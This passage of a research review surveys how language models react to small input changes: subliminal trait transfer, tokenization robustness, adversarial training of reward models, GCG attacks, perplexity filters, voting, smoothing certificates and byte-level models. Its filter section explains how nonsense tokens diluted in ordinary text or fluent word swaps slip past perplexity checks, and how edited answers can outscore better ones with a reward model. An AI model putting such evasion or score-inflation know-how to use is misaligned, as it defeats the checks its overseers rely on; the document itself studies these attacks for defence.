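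*The Owl Was Never in the Data* (Chauhan, 2025) tested 56 animals and attributed 78% of the reported effect to frequency bias in the measurements. Chauhan still thinks the mechanism is real but greatly overstated. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (Chauhan and Shah, 2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The link appeared for owls, eagles and wolves only in the instruction-tuned version, and for cats, dogs and elephants in neither version. Cats had shown a huge effect in Qwen, so the links differ between models.

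Velmurugan's *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) reports the most detailed test, which used 18 animals and 1,110 numbers. If entanglement in the output layer causes the effect, a number whose output vector is similar to an animal's should make that animal more likely. The average correlation was 0.19 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.11 in the 70-billion-parameter version, so similarity accounts for less than 4% of the variation in either model.

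Velmurugan also ran the models with pairs of different numbers and copied the whole internal state at the last position from one run into the other. When the state was inserted halfway through the 70B model, the final animal scores mostly followed it, with a coefficient of 0.77, where 1 would mean that the inserted state fully determined the scores. In the 8B model, the coefficient was only 0.04. Much of the relevant computation in the larger model therefore seems to happen well before the output layer.

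Two small Qwen3 models showed no positive link. Their tokenizer splits numbers into digits, so Velmurugan added up each number's digit scores. The correlation for three-digit numbers was about −0.05 in both models. Averaging the scores per token and mixing numbers of different lengths gave correlations of 0.10 and 0.23, but only because short and long numbers differ on both measures. The result for "23" and cats also came from a Qwen model. If that model's tokenizer also splits numbers into digits, "23" was two tokens, and the similarity of two output vectors can't fully explain the result.

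Entanglement can produce hidden transfer in an artificial setting. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) trained a student model without teaching it anything about one token, then tried different output vectors for that token. An unrelated vector produced no leakage. Across 27 vectors, the token's score generally rose more when its vector was more similar to its neighbours' vectors.

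It is doubtful that this explains the original experiments with number lists. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* that the trait can pass to a student without entanglement across the vocabulary. They trace the transfer to "divergence tokens", the rare places in the training data where teachers with different preferences would have written different tokens.

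Subliminal learning is fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) studied it with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on instead of all the weights. Only some open models showed the effect, and minor changes to the surrounding prompt sometimes changed its size greatly. When the researchers fine-tuned without a chat template, the effect disappeared.

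## What makes models less sensitive to small changes, and what does it cost?

Some repairs fix only one kind of fault. GlitchPatch replaces the numbers that represent faulty tokens, and token healing fixes prompts that end inside a token. Neither helps when a request is misspelled or includes an irrelevant sentence. Broader remedies change the training, clean the input, combine several answers or remove the tokenizer. Most work best against the kind of change they were designed for.

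### Training on varied tokens

A model trained only on canonical tokens can learn to handle others if it is later trained on them. BPE-dropout produces such tokens by randomly skipping some of the tokenizer's merges. In the toy vocabulary, "the" is normally one token, but skipping the last merge gives "th" and "e". *StochasTok* (2025) explains that BPE-dropout is awkward to apply to an existing model because it changes the vocabulary. Its method instead randomly splits some canonical tokens into two smaller tokens that are already in the vocabulary.

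Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on questions about the letters in words. They also designed Uniform-K, which chooses evenly among all segmentations with a given number of splits, because StochasTok can't produce every segmentation. For example, StochasTok can't cut "revolution" into "re", "vol" and "ution" if neither "revol" nor "volution" is in the vocabulary.

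| Tokens used in fine-tuning | Accuracy with canonical tokens (%) | Accuracy with random segmentation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical only | 94.0 | 64.2 |
| StochasTok, one split per ten tokens | 94.8 | 83.1 |
| StochasTok, one split per two tokens | 94.8 | 94.3 |
| Uniform-K, one split per two tokens | 96.2 | 95.6 |

The model lost no accuracy on ordinary input, and it takes no more compute to run. But a model that handles almost any random segmentation can still fail on one chosen to mislead it. When the researchers searched for the segmentation of each question that most favoured a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 6.1% with canonical fine-tuning and to 69.6% with Uniform-K fine-tuning.

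Questions about letters are an extreme case. On six general benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with no special training lost only about two to seven points when the questions were randomly split into tokens. Splitting the ten solved examples in the prompt the same way recovered some of the loss. On one set of science questions, the loss shrank from 6.8 points to 2.4.

*Pretraining Language Models with Subword Regularization* (2026) warns that varying tokens only during fine-tuning may conflict with what a model learned in pretraining. The Llama results suggest this needn't be a serious problem, at least when the test questions resemble the fine-tuning data.

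Training a model on varied tokens can make it slightly worse on ordinary text. *Nested Byte-Level Vocabularies Are Cheap to Deploy and Expensive to Share* (2026) measures how many bits a model needs to encode each byte of text, where fewer is better. At the original vocabulary size, a model trained with BPE-dropout did 1.40% worse than one trained normally. When the vocabulary was capped at 2,048 entries, the normal model needed 2.37 bits per byte and the BPE-dropout model needed 1.93. A model trained on several vocabulary sizes needed only 1.46, but it did 3.44% worse at the original size.

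### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds deliberately damaged texts to the training data. Tamber and colleagues tried it on models that score texts, including the reward models that developers use to rate a chatbot's answers during the chatbot's training. They penalised the scoring model whenever it gave a damaged text a higher score than the original.

The table shows how often each kind of attack succeeded against the reward model. In the first three, a program repeatedly edited the worse of two answers to try to make it outscore the better one. The last attack succeeded if adding an unrelated sentence to a good answer raised its score. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered pairs in which the model scored the better answer higher.

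| Training | Typos and word edits (%) | Gradient-guided swaps (%) | Masked-model swaps (%) | Added sentence (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 93.3 | 95.3 | 99.3 | 2.33 | 63.3 |
| Typos and word edits | 67.0 | 88.0 | 96.0 | 1.79 | 63.0 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7 | 68.3 | 97.0 | 2.04 | 63.2 |
| Small shifts in embeddings | 89.0 | 92.7 | 98.0 | 1.99 | 63.3 |
| Added sentences | 85.0 | 92.0 | 97.7 | 0.03 | 63.4 |
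| Paraphrases | 92.7 | 94.0 | 98.7 | 2.23 | 62.7 |
| All except paraphrases | 62.7 | 64.7 | 97.0 | 0.03 | 62.9 |

Training on one kind of edit gave some protection against others, but very little against the fluent replacements that a masked language model suggests. Even the combined training only slowed those attacks, raising the average number of steps from 49 to 83. Some of the successful attacks may not reveal errors by the model, because dozens of fluent changes could turn a bad answer into a better one.

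Training a model to resist one kind of change can also make it more vulnerable to another. In a model that ranks search results, training on typos raised the success rate of attacks that add sentences from 21.1% to 23.0%. Training on added sentences raised the success rate of gradient-guided swaps from 97.9% to 100%.

Performance on unaltered text hardly changed, falling by 0.4 points in the reward model with combined training and rising slightly in the two kinds of search model. Chatbots trained with the more robust reward models won slightly more comparisons than they lost against chatbots trained with the normal one. But the reward and search models only produce scores, and Tamber and colleagues note that similar training has often reduced the ordinary performance of models that write text.

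Gabrielli and colleagues tried to protect a text-writing model against GCG's nonsense prompts. Their method, inverse language modelling, also trains the model to recover its prompt from the gradients that its prediction errors produce. GCG succeeded against the normally trained model 95.9% of the time. One variant of the method reduced this to 82.8%, but perplexity on ordinary text rose slightly, from 4.83 to 5.08.

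Another variant reduced GCG's success rate to 0.8%, with a perplexity of 5.79. The researchers retrained the models and got the same result, but they say it needs deeper investigation. The training may have made the gradients useless to GCG without removing the strings that would work. A search without gradients could test this, but GCG was the only attack they tried on these models. The models also had three layers and learned from simple children's stories, so the result may not hold for a large chatbot.

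### Cleaning the input first

A spelling checker can turn "teh" back into "the" before the tokenizer runs. This takes very little computation, but the checker may also wrongly change an unusual name or a variable in a program. A language model can use the context to avoid some of these mistakes.

Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, compared this kind of cleaning with several other methods. They damaged the instructions for three classification tasks and left the texts to be classified alone. One program changed letters. The other, TextFooler, swapped words for supposed synonyms, which could turn "the given pair of sentences" into "the made coupling of condemns". Both programs looked for the edits that lowered accuracy most. The researchers measured the relative loss:

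performance drop = 1 − (accuracy with damaged instruction / accuracy with clean instruction)

The table gives averages for Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5, an older and smaller model.

| Method | Drop after word swaps (%) | Drop after letter edits (%) | Average reduction in drop (%) | Accuracy with clean instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.4 | 7.7 | – | 80.1 |
| Replace words to lower perplexity | 18.2 | 11.0 | −16.3 | 79.3 |
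| Vote over five rewritten instructions | 13.0 | 3.7 | 33.3 | 80.0 |
| Train the model to represent damaged and clean text alike | 11.3 | 5.3 | 33.8 | 79.8 |
| Ask the model to restore the instruction | 13.0 | 1.6 | 41.7 | 80.0 |
| Ask up to five times | 12.5 | 1.5 | 44.3 | 80.0 |
| Fine-tune the model to restore text, ask up to five times | 7.2 | 3.0 | 59.2 | 79.1 |

Asking the model to restore the instruction removed most of the harm from letter edits. It helped much less with word swaps, probably because a substitute like "condemns" is a real word and gives little hint that the original was "sentences". Repeating the request added little improvement.

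The fine-tuned model has an advantage in this comparison because its training data, though drawn from other tasks, included text damaged by the same two programs used in the test. Lowering perplexity made results worse. That method replaces up to ten important words with more probable ones, which aren't necessarily the ones the writer meant.

A company can clean a fixed instruction once and reuse the result for thousands of texts, but cleaning users' messages adds at least one model call per message. Cleaning can also go wrong without anyone noticing. In the tests with invisible characters, when Qwen3-30B rewrote a maths problem inaccurately, it usually got the answer wrong.

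### Filtering out improbable text

A filter can reject text with high perplexity instead of trying to repair it. Gabrielli and colleagues measured perplexity with a separate Llama model and found averages of about 44 for ordinary sentence beginnings and 17,344 for the GCG strings that replaced them. A filter that rejected anything above 1,000 would catch a typical GCG string and let ordinary sentences through.

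The filter has trouble with mixed text because perplexity is an average. Suppose a prompt has 190 ordinary tokens and ten tokens of nonsense. The average surprise is then

(190 × ln 44 + 10 × ln 17,344) / 200 ≈ 4.08

which gives a perplexity of only about 59. A filter can avoid this by checking short stretches separately, but short stretches of ordinary text vary more, so it will also raise more false alarms. Computer code, product numbers and text in a rare language can all look improbable. If a filter wrongly rejects one message in a thousand, a service that receives a million messages a day will turn away a thousand harmless ones.

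Fluent edits are harder to catch because every part of the text is plausible. "Thin" is a normal word to use about a plot, and the sentence about sleeping cats is good English. A filter flags unlikely text, so it tends to miss words suggested by a masked language model, which are likely ones. Programs that search for nonsense prompts can also be made to favor fluent text, though this makes the search harder. A line of three dashes would pass most filters too, since it is common in ordinary documents.

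### Asking several times and taking a vote

Another approach is to run the model on several versions of a prompt and take the most common answer. The versions can use different formats, segmentations or small random edits. Suppose each of five versions has an 80% chance of a right answer, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least three are right:

P = C(5,3) × 0.8³ × 0.2² + C(5,4) × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

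The error rate falls from 20% to about 6%, at the cost of five runs instead of one.

That gain depends on the errors being independent. If a model gets the same 80% of questions right in all five versions, the vote is also right only 80% of the time. If the errors are shared on half of the questions and independent on the rest, the majority is right about 87% of the time. Voting can also lower accuracy. On a question where each version has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right about 32% of the time.

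Voting can't correct an error that most of the answers share, and in practice errors are often shared. GPT-5 mini got some of the business hypotheses wrong all ten times. In the test by Agrawal and colleagues, voting over five rewritten instructions did worse than cleaning the instruction once. All five rewrites came from the same damaged text, so they could easily share a misunderstanding. Voting also needs answers that a program can count, so it can't choose among five different essays.

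### What a certificate guarantees

Randomised smoothing takes a much larger vote, over many randomly altered copies of an input, to prove that certain edits can't change the answer. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues gave a precise guarantee for classifiers that vote this way, and other researchers have adapted the idea to text.

One version hides words. Suppose a film review has 100 words. The program makes many copies, each showing ten randomly chosen words and hiding the rest, and a classifier labels every copy. It labels 80% of them negative, so the review's label is negative. If someone then replaces one word, only the 10% of copies that show that word can get a different label, so the majority stays negative. Replacing more words affects more copies.

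| Words replaced | Copies that show at least one of them (%) | Lowest possible vote for "negative" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 70.0 |
| 2 | 19.1 | 60.9 |
| 3 | 27.3 | 52.7 |
| 4 | 34.8 | 45.2 |

Even if three replacements switched every affected copy to "positive", "negative" would still win. This holds no matter which words someone chooses or which search program they use. Four replacements might change the result, so the certificate covers at most three. It also covers only replacements, because inserting a sentence would shift the text and need a different calculation.

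The program can't label every possible copy, so it estimates the 80% from a sample. With 100 copies and 80 votes for "negative", the true share could plausibly be as low as 72%, which is enough to cover only two replacements. Larger samples give stronger certificates but take more runs. Hiding 90% of the words also makes the classifier less accurate. A wrong answer can still be certified, because the certificate guarantees only that the answer will stay the same.

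### Models that read bytes

A model that reads bytes has no vocabulary of word pieces, so a typo can't break a familiar token into unfamiliar parts. Misspelling "the" as "teh" swaps two bytes and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. Byte-level models also have no glitch tokens like " SolidGoldMagikarp".

The simplest byte models need a lot of compute. Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) say in *Bolmo* that byte sequences are on average at least four times as long as token sequences. Attention compares each position with the earlier ones, so four times the length means about 16 times as many comparisons. Newer designs group the bytes into patches inside the network and run the largest part of the model once per patch rather than once per byte.

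*Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025) compares H-Net, a design of this kind, with a token model trained on the same text. Both used 0.69 billion operations per byte, although H-Net had more parameters. They were tested on HellaSwag, where a model picks the best of four endings to a passage, so guessing gives 25%.

| Text | Token model (%) | H-Net (%) |
|---|---|---|
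| Clean | 58.0 | 62.2 |
| All capitals | 43.0 | 61.7 |
| Random capitals | 28.0 | 44.1 |
| Some characters repeated | 28.5 | 33.0 |
| Some characters deleted | 30.7 | 34.7 |
| Capitals with spaces between them | 31.6 | 31.1 |

H-Net did much better with capitals. With deleted or repeated characters, its lead was about the same as on clean text, so most of it may reflect a better model. Reading bytes isn't enough by itself. In a smaller comparison, a plain byte model scored 30.7% on damaged text, against 30.9% for the token model, and was 14 points worse on clean text.

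*Going Deeper With Memories* (2026) also reports a small gain. Its byte model averaged 29.00% over clean and damaged versions of HellaSwag, compared with 27.73% for a standard Transformer, but both scores are close to what random guessing would score.

*TokSuite* compares tokenizers more cleanly, because its 14 models have the same design and starting values. The models with a byte tokenizer and with TokenMonster, an unusual tokenizer, were substantially more robust than those with standard ones. The byte model achieved this with about 100 gigabytes of training text, compared with 471 for the model with Gemma 2's tokenizer. But every model had trouble with decorative Unicode letters and with technical notation such as LaTeX, which scientists use to write formulas.

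Converting an existing token model into a byte model is cheaper than training one from scratch. Minixhofer and colleagues converted a 7-billion-parameter model using less than 1% of a typical pretraining budget. The result stayed competitive on standard benchmarks and was much better at questions about characters. Byte models are still a problem to run because they normally write one byte at a time, which makes moving data through the computer's memory a bottleneck, according to *Fast Byte Latent Transformer* (2026). The paper's own design writes several bytes at once. When *Bolmo* appeared in December 2025, all the leading models still used tokens.

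Many of the problems in the earlier sections don't come from the tokenizer. A byte model can still link a sentence pattern to a type of answer, overlook "not", let a hint of 175 influence its answer or misidentify whose turn it is. A Cyrillic "а" still has different bytes from a Latin "a".

### Do larger models and reasoning solve the problem?

More training data can make a token model more robust without any special method. *Byte Latent Transformer* (2024) compares two 8-billion-parameter Llama models, one trained on 16 times as much data as the other. The extra data raised accuracy on damaged HellaSwag passages from 56.9% to 64.3%, but on clean passages only from 79.1% to 80.7%. A byte model trained on the smaller amount of data also scored 64.3% on the damaged passages. On tests of manipulating letters and words, the token models' score fell from 27.5% to 20.0% with more data, while the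 byte model scored 54.1%.

Whether larger models are less sensitive depends on the kind of change, according to results from 2025 and 2026. Larger Qwen3 models lost less performance when their input was retokenized, and larger Gemma 3 models responded to "not" more often. But the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was more sensitive to the character separating examples than the 8-billion-parameter version, and larger models were no better at continuing a prompt that ended inside a token. *TokSuite* also found that differences in robustness between tokenizers persisted in larger models.

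Reasoning has mixed effects too. DeepSeek's reasoning model handled invisible characters much better than its chat model, but Qwen3-235B did worse on shuffled words when it reasoned first. With a short system prompt, reasoning nearly stopped Claude Opus 5 from writing a document in response to three dashes, but reasoning made no difference without a system prompt.

Larger models and reasoning seem to help most when the original text is damaged but recoverable, and less when the model is wrong about what kind of text it is reading or what it should write next. This is tentative because companies change the data, training and size of their models together, and few of these tests included the leading models of late 2026.

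### When the answer should change

A model can also be too insensitive to small changes. "Do not restart the server" and "Do now restart the server" differ by one letter, and a missing decimal point turns a dose of 1.0 mg into 10 mg. A program that cleans the input might "correct" the instruction or the dose to a more common version. If the context doesn't show which version was meant, the model should ask.

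Training a model to ignore small edits can also teach it to ignore differences in meaning if some of the edits change the meaning. An automatic similarity check may not catch those edits, since sentence encoders can rate opposite statements as similar. Tamber and colleagues' penalty for damaged texts is safer in this respect. It applies only when the damaged text scores higher than the original, so the model can still give a lower score to an answer that an edit has made worse. But their paraphrase training pushes the scores of the original and the paraphrase together even when the paraphrase is inaccurate.

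Certificates have the same problem in a stricter form. If a classifier is certified to keep its label when any one word is replaced, it must give "The acting is good" and "The acting is bad" the same label, so it must be wrong about one of them. For short texts, a certificate that covers more replaced words can therefore be a sign of a worse classifier.

Sensitivity tests should include both edits that preserve the correct answer and edits that change it. A model that gives the same answer to everything would pass any test that used only typos and paraphrases. Training data can also include both kinds of edit. McCoy and colleagues reduced the errors of their natural language inference models by adding sentence pairs that used nearly the same words but had a different correct answer.
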